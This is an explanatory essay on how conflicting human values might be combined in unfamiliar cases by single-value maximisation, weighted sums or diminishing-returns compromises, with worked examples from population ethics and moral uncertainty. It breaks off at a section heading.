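# Conflicting values in unfamiliar cases: a compromise with diminishing returns, or one value maximised

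## Why a person's values give different answers in unfamiliar cases

Most people care about several things, such as happiness, freedom, fairness, the people close to them and the promises they have made. In everyday life these values mostly favour the same choice. Stealing a neighbour's savings, for example, is wrong by any of them. But when someone faces an unfamiliar choice, such as whether to bring billions of extra people into existence or to trade ordinary life for a drug that gives permanent contentment, happiness may favour one option and freedom the other. The person may have no settled view about which should win. Such a person has underdefined preferences, meaning that in some situations their preferences give no single answer, even to an observer who knows everything about them.

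Conflicts between a person's values in unfamiliar cases mattered little while nobody could bring those cases about. They matter more for anyone with great power to change the world, and especially for an AI system that acts on a person's behalf, since the system needs some rule for cases the person never thought about. It could maximise one value, add the values up, or look for a compromise that partly satisfies several of them.

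### Moral systems that fit the same ordinary cases

The blogger Scott Alexander (2018) observes in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* that even when two measures correlate strongly, the top scorer on one is rarely the top scorer on the other. The person with the strongest grip, for example, has strong arms, but usually not the strongest arms. Measures of happiness show a similar pattern. Scandinavian countries rank first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask about meaning.

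Alexander traces this to how people learn the word "happiness". A child hears adults call a rich man with a loving family happy, and a prisoner in chronic pain unhappy. Satisfaction, pleasant feeling and meaning would each explain both judgements, so the child cannot learn from them how much each one counts. Two adults might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and not notice that they hold different concepts until somebody asks them whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

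He thinks moral systems have the same history. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict moral rules all condemn robbing the poor and approve of charity. But taken far enough, utilitarianism leads to a universe full of rats on heroin (his deliberately absurd example), and a religious morality leads to everyone spending eternity singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares this to the transit map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the lines run the same way, so it makes no difference which one a passenger takes. Past West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

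He prefers the map to the comparison with grip and arm strength because the answers diverge further in the moral case. Someone with a superb grip still has pretty good arms, but a religious believer would consider a universe of euphoric nervous tissue an abomination.

The split also occurs within individuals. Alexander describes his own morality as an attempt to follow the Red, Green and Yellow train lines at once, which works only while they share a track. Utilitarianism serves him well enough as long as creating and destroying people is hard. If it became easy, utilitarianism would divide into a version that favours creating ever more people and a version that opposes creating any, and he finds both awful. Whichever line he followed to the end, he would feel how far it had taken him from the others.

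Alexander limits the problem to people who, like him, think morality depends on human conceptions of it. Anyone who believes in moral facts that hold regardless of human attitudes can say that one line is correct and the task is to find it. A commenter on a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong objected that if Alexander had no real moral system, he should be indifferent to both extremes, so his disgust must come from a system he already has. Another commenter replied that instinctive reactions come before considered judgement, and that a person can recoil from an outcome and still have no considered judgement about it after careful reflection. The reply seems right, because disgust at Richmond and at Warm Springs is good evidence of what a person rejects but doesn't determine which point between them to choose.

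### Judgements that hold only against a normal background

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests that people have partial preferences rather than a complete ranking of possible worlds. A partial preference is a small comparison inside a mental model that leaves nearly everything out. Armstrong's *Simple and Composite Partial Preferences* gives everyday examples: this painting is better than that one, getting punched is unpleasant, that was embarrassing. A short hypothetical question is often enough to bring one out. Other questions bring out several at once, such as whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, given a 10% chance that all of them die. Most people would have to reason their way to an answer.

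Armstrong's *Partial Preferences and Models* puts the idea formally. Split a description of the world into foreground variables *y*, which the person is thinking about, and background variables *z*, which the person is ignoring, and write the whole world as *y* + *z*. A partial preference consists of two foreground values, *y*⁺ and *y*⁻, and the judgement that

*y*⁺ + *z* is a better world than *y*⁻ + *z*, for every background *z* in a set *Z*.

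Someone deciding whether to walk or run home thinks about tiredness and about being late. Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft are background facts, which are irrelevant only while they stay within a normal range. If Voyager 2 were about to hit the walker, its position would affect the choice. So *Z* contains a person's expectations about what the world is like, which Armstrong notes are implicit, incomplete and often wrong. On this account, an unfamiliar case is a world whose background lies outside *Z*, so the person's judgement did not cover it.

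Armstrong soon revised the definition. His *Toy Model Piece 1* (2019) explains that a comparison between two fixed values cannot express something as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is".

A person can have strong preferences that are still underdefined. In slides for a talk, *"Generalised" Models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Such a person could hold all three commitments with full conviction while Croatia was part of a communist Yugoslavia. When the country broke up, the strength of those convictions did not determine which commitment should give way. Armstrong expects powerful AI to produce more changes of this kind. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he said that a system grows more capable partly by changing its model of the world, and that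 goals left as someone naively defined them in the old model will then go badly wrong.

### One hundred simulated introductions

Armstrong's *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata* (2019) gives a clear example of underdefined preferences from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of well-being, which the online textbook utilitarianism.net, in its chapter *Population Ethics*, writes as the number of people times their average well-being. Average utilitarians want the highest average. The Alignment Forum's entry on population ethics distinguishes the two views by whether it is better for a happy person to exist if they raise the total but lower the average. Total utilitarians think it is, and average utilitarians think it isn't.

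Armstrong had earlier suggested a compromise view that ranks people from worst-off to best-off and discounts each successive person's lifetime well-being a little more, so that the worst-off count most. With a discount factor of 0.99, a world with one person at 1,000 scores 1,000. Adding someone at 900 raises the score to 900 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,890, and a total utilitarian would agree that this is an improvement. Adding someone at 1 lowers the score to 1 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 991, and an average utilitarian would agree that this is worse.

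Armstrong imagines a person who has never thought about population ethics. In his example, researchers simulate introducing this person to the subject in a hundred reasonable, slightly different ways, and ask for an opinion at the end of each run. The person endorses total utilitarianism in 45 runs, average utilitarianism in 15, and some compromise in 40. Armstrong stipulates that there is nothing more to learn about the person's potential opinions.

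Another ten thousand runs would only measure the 45-15-40 split more precisely. They would not reveal what the person really thinks, because the runs are not noisy readings of a hidden opinion. A perfect brain scan might predict which presentation leads to which answer, but it would not show which presentation was the right one to give.

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives several reasons to doubt that even a fully informed version of the person would know the answer. Reading the same books in a different order might lead them to different conclusions. Their choice of a procedure for reflecting on their values might depend on the weather or on breakfast, and so might their judgment of which choice best represents them. Carlsmith's deeper worry assumes that there are no values out in the world to discover. In that case, if a person can't work out from what they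 know now how to trade one basic value against another, it is hard to see why they could with complete knowledge.

Carlsmith allows that most routes of reflection may converge, or at least agree on a good deal. He thinks few of anyone's idealised selves would want to maximise helium, for instance. Armstrong assumes in his example that the routes don't converge, so the example shows the problem that would arise if real people split 45-15-40, but is not evidence that they would.

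Armstrong calls what remains fuzziness and distinguishes it from uncertainty. More information can remove uncertainty, which is ignorance about the world, but not fuzziness, which is a way of resolving an ambiguity between preferences. The two can look alike from outside, because an agent that gives weight to several values behaves much like one that does not know which value is correct. In response to Armstrong's earlier proposals, the computer engineer Wei Dai had raised the worry that an AI that is careful only because it is unsure what people value would stop being careful once it found out. An AI that is careful because of fuzziness would stay careful as it learned more.

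Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to this idea fifteen years earlier in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He used "spread" for cases where that extrapolation has several probable outcomes, and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. "Spread" covers both wishes that are merely hard to compute and wishes that could truly go either way, two kinds that Armstrong separates.

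Armstrong concedes that it is unrealistic to start with a set of weights on well-defined theories. People start with partial preferences, or with examples of good and bad behaviour from a narrow range of circumstances. Facts about the person do not determine how to turn these into weights either, so someone has to decide.

### Four ways to resolve the case

To act for the person, an agent has to turn the 45-15-40 split into a rule for choosing. It starts with a set of value functions, each of which scores outcomes by a single value. For example, a happiness function ranks contented captivity above anxious freedom, while an autonomy function ranks them the other way. A weight is a number that sets how much one value function counts relative to the others. If happiness has weight 2 and autonomy has weight 1, gaining one point of happiness makes up for losing two points of autonomy.

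Weights on different values have little meaning unless the values are scored on a common scale. For example, eight billion people with an average well-being of 5 have a total well-being of 40 billion. If the total and the average are added with weights of 45 and 15, the average has almost no effect on the sum. Normalising value functions before combining them puts them on a common scale, for instance by scoring the worst available outcome 0 and the best 1. In a discussion under his *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Armstrong describes the purpose of normalisation as preventing a 1% weight on a value function multiplied by 100 from looking like a 100% weight on the original function.

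Armstrong lists these options for the person in his example:

- Round the split to its largest part and treat the person as a total utilitarian. He calls this the sharpest choice.
- Normalise the three value functions and add them with weights 45-15-40.
- Normalise them and use equal weights, 1-1-1.
- Normalise them and keep 45-15-40, but combine them with a smooth minimum.

He regards all of these as valid because the example gives no rule for resolving an ambiguity. He offers the fuzzier choices, equal weights and the smooth minimum, to readers who fear that value is fragile, meaning that an outcome that leaves out one thing people care about may be close to worthless.

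A smooth minimum is a combination that mostly tracks the worst-satisfied value but gives the others some influence. One common formula, with weights *w* that sum to one, is

*M* = −(1/*k*) · ln(*w*₁*e*^(−*kV*₁) + … + *wₙe*^(−*kVₙ*)),

where a larger *k* brings the result closer to the plain minimum. Suppose two equally weighted values score 0.2 and 0.9, and *k* is 10. Their average is 0.55, but *M* is about 0.27. Raising the lower score by 0.1 lifts *M* by about 0.1. Raising the higher score by the same amount lifts it by less than a thousandth.

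A gentler way to get a similar effect is to apply a concave function to each value. Such a function has diminishing returns, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The square root, for example, rises by 10 over the first hundred units and by only about 4 over the next hundred. *When Goodharting is optimal* gives the example of a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun, which Armstrong does not think is as good as a universe with both. Suppose the balanced universe scores 1 on each value, and the lopsided one scores 2 on friendship and 0 on fun. Adding the scores gives each universe a total of 2. Adding their square roots still gives the balanced universe 2, but the lopsided one gets only about 1.4. A function with less curvature, meaning its returns diminish more slowly, would narrow the gap.

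A bounded function never exceeds a fixed limit, no matter how much of the good there is. For example, *x*/(1 + *x*) never reaches 1, however large *x* becomes. The square root is concave but unbounded, so enough friendship could still outweigh the loss of all fun.

Much of the interest in these devices comes from fear of Goodhart failure, a bad result caused by optimising hard for a stand-in that matched the real goal only in ordinary conditions. Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) describes an agent with 1,000 units of effort and a target that includes only five of the 105 things people care about. The agent puts 200 units into each of the five and nothing into the other hundred. Diminishing returns on the five don't lead it to put effort into the rest, because the target leaves them out. Armstrong accepts in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021)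 that this problem will remain whenever key variables are missing.

Fear of Goodhart failure is also one of the reasons Armstrong gives for choosing a fuzzy combination. Someone might choose it because they think it a good way to settle competing values, or because they want to cover an uncertainty that would be too dangerous for an AI to resolve. But they might also choose it only to protect against Goodhart failure, without believing that the person's values are fuzzy.

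One-value maximisation means making the outcome as good as possible by a single value, as when an agent rounds the 45-15-40 split to total utilitarianism. Under a weighted sum, the agent multiplies each value function by its weight, using weights such as 45-15-40 or 1-1-1, and adds the results without diminishing returns. A compromise with diminishing returns uses a concave function of each score, or a smooth minimum, so that each further gain to a value counts for less and several values are partly satisfied. Other proposals have representatives of the different values bargain with one another, or steer the agent away from unfamiliar cases. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where the spread is large and wait for people to decide.

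## The case for following one value, or a plain weighted sum

An agent acting for someone with a 45-15-40 split could treat the person as a total utilitarian, though this looks crude because the other 55 runs would have no influence. Philosophers have offered serious reasons for following a single value. Some think only one value is fundamental, and the others matter because they serve it. Others think nobody can meaningfully weigh rival moral theories against each other, so an agent should act on whichever it finds most credible.

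### One good behind the many

McGrath's *Ethical Pluralism* calls a moral theory monist if it derives every moral principle from a single supreme one. Utilitarianism and the theory that all duties come from God's commands are both monist in this sense. Wendel's *Value Pluralism in Legal Ethics* (2000) emphasises that monists can rank options because they analyse apparently different values in terms of one.

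The classic argument that happiness is the one value comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*. People also call knowledge, freedom and beauty good in themselves, but Sidgwick thought that readers who imagined any of these having no effect on anyone's experience would stop finding it worth pursuing. He also thought that ordinary opinion praises these things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. When these values conflict, people need a common measure to choose between them, and Sidgwick could find none except happiness. He explained that the other values feel independent because people who think only about happiness tend to be bad at getting it, so they do better if they care about friends or truth for their own sake.

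If Sidgwick is right, unfamiliar cases are less puzzling than they look. Freedom usually accompanies happiness because people mostly know what suits them. A drug that gave permanent contentment would break that connection. Someone who still insisted on freedom would be following a rule of thumb outside the conditions that made it useful.

The correlation alone is no reason to favour happiness over freedom, though. A defender of freedom could reply that people mostly choose what makes them happy, so happiness is a good sign that they are living as they choose. Everyday cases fit both accounts, just as they fit several meanings of "happiness" in Alexander's essay. The argument therefore depends mostly on Sidgwick's thought experiment, which won't persuade someone who imagines the contentment drug and still thinks they would lose something by taking it.

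Monism also leaves the population case open. Total and average utilitarians can both hold that well-being is the only good, but they disagree about how to combine the well-being of different people.

### Acting on the most credible theory

A person can doubt monism and still follow one theory. Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, considers an agent whose most plausible ethical system mildly supports an action that a less plausible system strongly condemns. Gracely argues that the agent should act on the most defensible system rather than play safe and avoid the action, because ethical systems involve fundamentally different views of the moral world, so nobody can validly compare "mildly" in one with "strongly" in another.

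Philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory, a name that started as a put-down. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), Gustafsson's version is roughly that an option is acceptable if a theory permits it and the agent has at least as much confidence in that theory as in any other. He notes that many people already call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to do what their theory prescribes.

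The standard objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in Theory 1 and 40% in Theory 2, and must choose between going up and going down. Under Theory 1, going up is worth 5 and going down is worth 4, while under Theory 2, going up is worth 1 and going down is worth 4. According to My Favourite Theory, the agent should go up, which gains one unit by Theory 1 but loses three by Theory 2.

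Gustafsson points out that this objection assumes an exchange rate. Three units of Theory 2 outweigh one unit of Theory 1 only if the units are comparable, and moral theories don't usually include a rule for converting their units into those of other theories. For example, adding total and average utilitarianism unit for unit leaves the average view with almost no influence, and any other rate looks arbitrary.

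Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord raise other problems for the rule in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017). If an agent's favourite theory has only 10% of her credence, the rule could require her to choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than the alternative. It also gives her no reason to find out what the other theories recommend. And its advice depends on how she counts theories, because a theory divided into several versions may no longer be her favourite.

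Gustafsson answers the counting problem by treating two theories as the same only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. The philosopher William MacAskill had objected to this answer with the example of a person who is almost sure that benefits to the worse-off matter more, but unsure how much more. Her credence is spread over many versions of that view, so plain utilitarianism could be her favourite theory even though she thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Gustafsson replies that a theory containing an arbitrary number deserves somewhat less credence for that reason.

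The reply is hard to accept for Armstrong's example. The person endorsed "some compromise" in 40 runs and total utilitarianism in 45. Even if the person's opinions stayed the same, counting slightly different compromises separately would put each of them further behind, and counting two versions of total utilitarianism separately could put compromise first.

### A plan that every theory ranks lower

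Gustafsson came to reject My Favourite Theory because of a problem that doesn't depend on an exchange rate. An agent starts with 50% credence in each of two theories and knows that a new paper contains a strong new argument for one of them. If the paper supports Theory 1, the agent's credence in Theory 1 will rise to 60% and the agent will face choice A. If it supports Theory 2, the agent's credence in Theory 2 will rise to 60% and the agent will face choice B.

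| Option | Value by Theory 1 | Value by Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice A: up | 5 | 1 |
| Choice A: down | 4 | 4 |
| Choice B: up | 1 | 5 |
| Choice B: down | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory recommends going up at A, because Theory 1 leads there, and going up at B, because Theory 2 leads there. If Theory 1 is true, the new argument is 60% likely to support it, so at the start this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Going down at both choices would be worth 4 for certain. The figures are the same if Theory 2 is true, so the agent knowingly follows the worse plan whichever theory is correct. In general, if the new argument shifts credence by *ε*, going up is worth 3 + 4*ε*, which is less than 4 whenever *ε* is below a quarter.

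Gustafsson gives a second version in which a separate chance event determines the stakes, which avoids the possible oddity of making the choice on offer depend on what a philosophy paper says. The result is similar. With the same shift in credence, the rule produces a plan worth 5.3 by each theory when a plan worth 6 was available.

The agent could avoid the loss by fixing a plan at the start and sticking to it. But that would mean ignoring new moral evidence, and Gustafsson sees no reason why the agent's opinions at one moment should bind it permanently.

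The objection also hits several rules that give minority theories more of a say:

- My Favourite Option chooses whatever is most likely to be right.
- The Borda rule gives each option points for its rank in each theory, then weights the points by credence.
- Range normalisation scores the available options from 0 to 1 by every theory before adding.
- Variance normalisation equalises how widely each theory's scores spread around their average.

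When there are only two options, each of these rules assigns the two theories equal stakes. The agent therefore follows the theory it has more credence in, and goes up both times.

Normalising over every possible option wouldn't help. There could always be more happiness, so total utilitarianism has no best possible option. Normalising over the agent's whole set of plans avoids the loss, but then the right choice at A depends on what the agent could have done at B, which it can no longer reach.

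Adding the theories' values at a fixed exchange rate avoids this problem. If one plan is better than another according to every theory, it has the higher sum under any positive weights. The rate may be arbitrary, but an agent who keeps it fixed can't end up with a plan that is worse than an alternative according to every theory. Gustafsson concludes that this might still be the best approach, though he leaves open the possibility that rationality requires being certain of one moral theory.

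Following one value forever also avoids the loss that comes from switching favourites. An agent that settled on Theory 1 at the start would go up at A and down at B, and that plan scores 4.6 by Theory 1. Switching matters for a person whose preferences are underdefined, because the theory they currently favour might depend on which introduction to population ethics they heard last. Suppose each theory is the favourite half the time, for reasons unrelated to which is true. An agent that always followed its current favourite would then have an expected score of 3 by each theory, since it would score 5 half the time and 1 the other half.

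### The robot and the two squares

Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a case in which maximising one value is correct, even though it looks like a mistake. A robot stands in a row of squares and each turn can move one square left or right, or stay put. One reward function gives a point for each turn spent on the left square, and another gives a point for each turn spent on the right square. Neither rewards the middle square, and the two never give a reward on the same turn. The robot puts 50.1% probability on the left function being correct and 49.9% on the right, and it cannot find out more.

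Over 1,000 turns, counted from when the robot first reaches a rewarded square, staying on the left has an expected reward of 501, and staying on the right 499. If the robot moves back and forth, it spends every other turn in the middle and only 250 turns on each rewarded square, for a total expected reward of 250. Its best policy is to go left and stay there.

An agent that cares only about the right square should approve in advance a rule that sends the robot to the likelier square to stay, even though it seems unfair that a gap of 0.2 percentage points should leave the right square with nothing. When the agent has to decide, it knows the robot will be unsure between the two functions, but not which will turn out likelier. Under this rule, it has an even chance of 1,000 points or none, so it expects 500. If the robot alternates instead, the agent gets 250. An agent that cares only about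 the left square should approve the rule for the same reason. Armstrong describes this as agreement *ex ante*, before anyone knows the probabilities. The agent that cares about the right square would object only after learning that it had lost.

Alternating is a weak comparison, however. The robot could spend half its time on the left, cross once, and spend the rest on the right. That would waste only one turn, leaving 999 points, or about 499.5 for each function. So the rule the two agents approve beats a sensible split by half a point per function. When each turn is worth as much as the one before, concentrating on one value is not a mistake, but it gains little. Armstrong gets a very different answer when the rewards have diminishing returns.

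The agreement also depends on each function having an equal chance of being the more likely one. Armstrong doubts that this holds for the values people most want an AI to learn. An accurate description of a good life is probably complicated, so a learning process that favours simple hypotheses will give it a low probability and give some crude substitute a higher one. An agent that cared about the accurate description would have no reason to approve the rule.

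In a comment on *When Goodharting is optimal*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out another limit, which is that the robot can't learn which function is correct. If it could, finding out first would almost always be better than committing straight away to the likelier one. Armstrong agreed. But a person whose values are fuzzy may have nothing further to find out.

### Adding the values up

For the robot, following the likelier function and maximising the weighted sum lead to the same choice. In other cases the two rules usually differ, and most of the philosophers discussed here who reject My Favourite Theory prefer the sum. The default rule in *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An agent multiplies the strength of each theory's reasons for an option by its credence in that theory, then adds up the results.

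They give the example of Alice, who has £20. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant or buy four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do but not how strong her duties to distant strangers are. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the duty is strong, which would make the nets better by 50 units, and a 90% chance that it is weak, which would make the meal better by 2. Weighted by probability, the nets' advantage is 5 units and the meal's is 1.8, so the weighted sum favours the nets even though she thinks the duty is probably weak.

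People already reason like this about ordinary risks. Greaves and Ord mention locking a bicycle outside the office. The chance of theft on any one day is small, but locking the bike is much less trouble than losing it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi also supports the weighted sum, although it does not determine the weights.

A sum also seems to leave room for compromise. In his research agenda for building one utility function from a person's partial preferences, Armstrong proposes to normalise conflicting preferences, weight them and add them. He expects that any compromise "will then appear naturally" from the sum, because preferences are rarely completely opposed. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

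Whether compromise appears depends on what the person can get. Say an agent divides a budget between friendship and fun, spending a share *x* on friendship and the rest on fun. Suppose each value rises in proportion to spending and reaches 1 if it gets the whole budget. With weight *w* on friendship and 1 − *w* on fun, the sum is

*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*) = (1 − *w*) + (2*w* − 1)*x*.

If *w* is above one half, every increase in *x* raises the sum, so the whole budget goes to friendship, and if *w* is below one half, it all goes to fun. Changing the weight on friendship from 0.501 to 0.499 moves the entire budget from friendship to fun.

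On a graph with friendship on one axis and fun on the other, the Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where neither value can increase without the other decreasing. In the budget example, the frontier is a straight line from all friendship to all fun, and maximising a weighted sum nearly always means choosing one of the ends.

The frontier bulges outwards if early spending achieves more than later spending. For instance, it takes less effort to keep up with friends who live nearby than with friends abroad. Suppose each value equals the square root of its share of the budget, so the frontier is a quarter-circle. Weights of 50.1 for friendship and 49.9 for fun now give friendship 50.2% of the budget, and weights of 60 and 40 give it about 69%. At 90 and 10, fun gets only about 1% of the budget but still reaches 11% of its maximum.

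These diminishing returns are in how much friendship an effort produces, not in how much each unit of friendship counts. So a plain weighted sum can produce a compromise in everyday life but stop producing one when circumstances change. An agent powerful enough to create more of either value at a constant rate per unit of effort would face the straight frontier, and the same weights that used to give it a balanced life would lead it to put all its effort into one value.

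A frontier can also bend inwards, when mixing two things spoils both. A house that is half silent retreat and half party venue might score 0.3 on each. At equal weights it scores 0.3 overall, while a pure retreat or a pure party house scores 0.5. Whatever the weights, at least one of the extremes scores higher than the mixture. A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* suggested that real frontiers often have both inward-bending and outward-bulging sections, and that the outward-bulging ones usually stop an agent from putting everything into one objective.

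### Trades that a weighted sum makes

Armstrong adds squares to the robot's world to show how the sum depends on the available options. One version has two shared squares. The first gives 0.7 points a turn by the left function and 0.5 by the right, and the second gives the reverse. With the original probabilities, the first shared square is worth 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5, or about 0.60 a turn, while the left square is worth only 0.501. So the robot goes to the first shared square and stays there, and the right function gets half a point a turn although it is the less likely of the two. The robot would return to the left square only if its probability for the left function rose above 62.5%.

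In another version, one square gives 1.5 points by the left function and takes away 0.1 by the right, and the other does the opposite. The first is worth about 0.70 a turn, so the robot goes there, and the score by the right function ends up lower than if the robot had done nothing. An agent that cared only about the right square should still have accepted this in advance, because an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 averages 0.7.

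The hostile squares have a larger total than the shared ones, 1.4 points against 1.2. If all four were available, maximising a weighted sum would therefore mean choosing a square that is slightly bad by one function instead of one that is good by both.

Armstrong expects hostile trade-offs when values are directly opposed, not merely competing for the same resources. His example is the conflict between keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering. The danger is greater if some possible futures are worse than extinction, because a small error in the weights could then make the difference between a very good outcome and a terrible one.

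### When the total view outweighs its rivals

One value can also dominate a weighted sum because far more is at stake under it than under the others. Greaves and Ord studied an agent that is unsure which theory of population ethics is right and chooses by expected moral value, which applies the same weighted sum to theories. They found that as the number of people affected grows, the agent comes to follow the total view, even if it gives that view very little credence and most of the other theories disagree.

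The simplest case is adding one person whose life is worth living but below average. Suppose the existing population averages 50 and the new person would be at 10. On the total view, adding them is always a gain of 10. On the average view it is a loss, but the loss shrinks as the population grows, because one person hardly affects a large average. With 9 existing people the average falls by 4 points, and with 999 it falls by 0.04. An agent with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, who counts a unit of each equally, would add the person once the population exceeded 395. Making each unit of the average view count a million times more would only raise that figure to about 396 million.

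The agent needs some credence in the total view, however little, and an exchange rate that doesn't change with the size of the population. Greaves and Ord also set aside theories that don't measure how much better one outcome is than another, leave some outcomes unranked, or rank them in circles. The rivals they consider include theories on which extra people add less and less value, up to a ceiling. Supporters of those theories wanted below-average lives to be good additions to a small population and bad additions to a large one. An agent that splits its credence between such a theory and the total view tends towards the opposite, because less and less is at stake on the bounded theory as the population grows.

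The theory that prevails may be a close relative of the total view rather than the total view itself. Critical-level theories count a new life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some threshold, and the total view sets that threshold at zero. An agent with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a theory with a threshold of 10 chooses as if it had 50% credence in a theory with a threshold of 2. If the extra lives would fall below the combined threshold, the case against creating them grows stronger as their number increases.

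Greaves and Ord test whether any of this could happen at realistic population sizes by comparing the total view with a view that counts only people who already exist or will exist whatever the agent does. They assume both views value a benefit to a living person equally. Suppose humanity can expect another million years with seven billion new people each century, and that giving up 0.1% of the present generation's well-being would cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The total view favours the sacrifice by 99 times as much as the other view opposes it. The agent should then make the sacrifice if its credence in the total view is more than about 1% of its credence in the other. For a scheme to settle 100,000 planets, their assumptions give a ratio of one hundred million.

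Some readers will take these results as evidence against adding theories up at all, and Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with them. The sum also commits the agent to a version of the repugnant conclusion. However large and happy a population is, the agent must prefer some much larger one in which every life is barely above the combined threshold. Greaves and Ord compare this to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises to use secret powers to provide an enormous reward in return. If the promised reward is big enough, even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify handing the wallet over.

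Greaves and Ord think the extinction and settlement cases are more like buying home insurance than paying Pascal's mugger. They argue that an honest enquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total view or its relatives, far more than anyone should have in the mugger's claim. That seems a fair defence of the extinction case, where the argument needs a credence of roughly 1%. It works less well for the repugnant conclusion, which follows from any credence above zero, and Greaves and Ord accept that expected value may need to be modified for such extreme cases.

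An agent could keep the weighted sum but change the scale. Greaves and Ord find that methods designed to give each theory equal influence make it much harder for the total view to dominate, though it still can under some of them. But an agent that rescales the theories for every new set of options is open to Gustafsson's objection. A permanent scale covering the largest population anyone could ever bring about would avoid that objection and limit the total view's influence, but the total view would then count for almost nothing in a choice about a few million people.

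## The case for a compromise with diminishing returns

An agent that maximises a weighted sum of its values can devote everything to one of them, because the thousandth unit of a good counts as much as the first. It can avoid this without changing the weights by giving each value diminishing returns, so that once happiness is plentiful, a first unit of something else is worth more than another unit of happiness.

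In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong explains why someone might want such a compromise. He thinks people who try to settle conflicts between values have aimed for too much elegance, and so have produced answers, such as the view that only pleasure matters, that ignore most of what humans care about. He would settle for an adequate answer. It must not lead to disaster by the person's current values, and every strongly held value must have a strong influence on it, unless the person's other values point firmly the other way.

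The method in that essay is still a weighted sum, so it can fail Armstrong's own test by giving nothing to a value that has nearly half the weight. Diminishing returns can prevent that.

### Dividing a budget among three values

Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 to divide among happiness, beauty and freedom, which have the weights 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 from Armstrong's example. As an idealisation, assume that each value's score equals the share of the budget spent on it, and that spending on one value neither helps nor harms the others. Real values are rarely so separate, and freedom can't be bought in measured amounts, but the simple case shows the effect of the curvature.

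The agent chooses the shares *x* that make the sum of

*w* · *x*^(1−*r*) / (1 − *r*)

over the three values as large as possible. Here *w* is the weight of a value and *r* sets the curvature. At *r* = 0 the expression is just *w* times *x*, the plain weighted sum. At *r* = 1 it would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm of *x* takes its place. (Apart from a constant, which makes no difference to the choice, the formula approaches the logarithm as *r* approaches 1.)

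A small extra amount spent on a value adds *w* · *x*^(−*r*) per unit. At *r* = 1, doubling the amount of a good halves what the next unit is worth, and at *r* = 2 it cuts it to a quarter. The best split is the one where the last penny adds the same amount wherever the agent spends it, because otherwise the agent could do better by moving a penny. Calling that common amount *λ* gives

*w* · *x*^(−*r*) = *λ*, and so *x* = (*w*/*λ*)^(1/*r*).

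Each share is therefore proportional to *w*^(1/*r*), and dividing each of these powers by their total gives the shares. For *r* = 1/2, the squared weights are 0.2025, 0.0225 and 0.16. They add up to 0.385, so happiness gets 0.2025/0.385, or 52.6%.

| Curvature *r* | Happiness (0.45) | Beauty (0.15) | Freedom (0.40) | Loss by the plain weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
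| 0.1 | 76.5% | 0.001% | 23.5% | 2.6% |
| 1/2 | 52.6% | 5.8% | 41.6% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 45% | 15% | 40% | 14.4% |
| 2 | 39.7% | 22.9% | 37.4% | 19.4% |
| Very large | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 25.9% |

The shares are more unequal than the weights when *r* is below 1, match the weights when *r* is 1, and are less unequal when *r* is above 1. When *r* is very large, the weights have little effect and the agent splits the budget into nearly equal thirds.

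Any *r* above zero also removes the sudden jump that makes a weighted sum so sensitive to its weights. Suppose Armstrong's hundred simulated introductions had come out slightly differently, so that the weights on happiness and freedom were swapped. At *r* = 0, the entire budget would move from happiness to freedom. About 11% would move at *r* = 1/2, 5% at *r* = 1, and just over 2% at *r* = 2.

The last column shows how much the even split loses if the person's values have no diminishing returns after all. Giving everything to happiness would score 0.45 on a plain weighted sum, while the even split scores a third, about 26% lower. This loss is modest only because there are just three values with similar weights. With a thousand values, an even split could forgo nearly all the benefit available from the most important one.

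The shares at *r* = 1/2 match those from a plain weighted sum when each value rises with the square root of spending. Here, though, the diminishing returns come from how the agent scores outcomes, so they persist however powerful the agent becomes. The formula also gives the same percentages whether the budget is 1 or a million.

### Ceilings and smooth minimums

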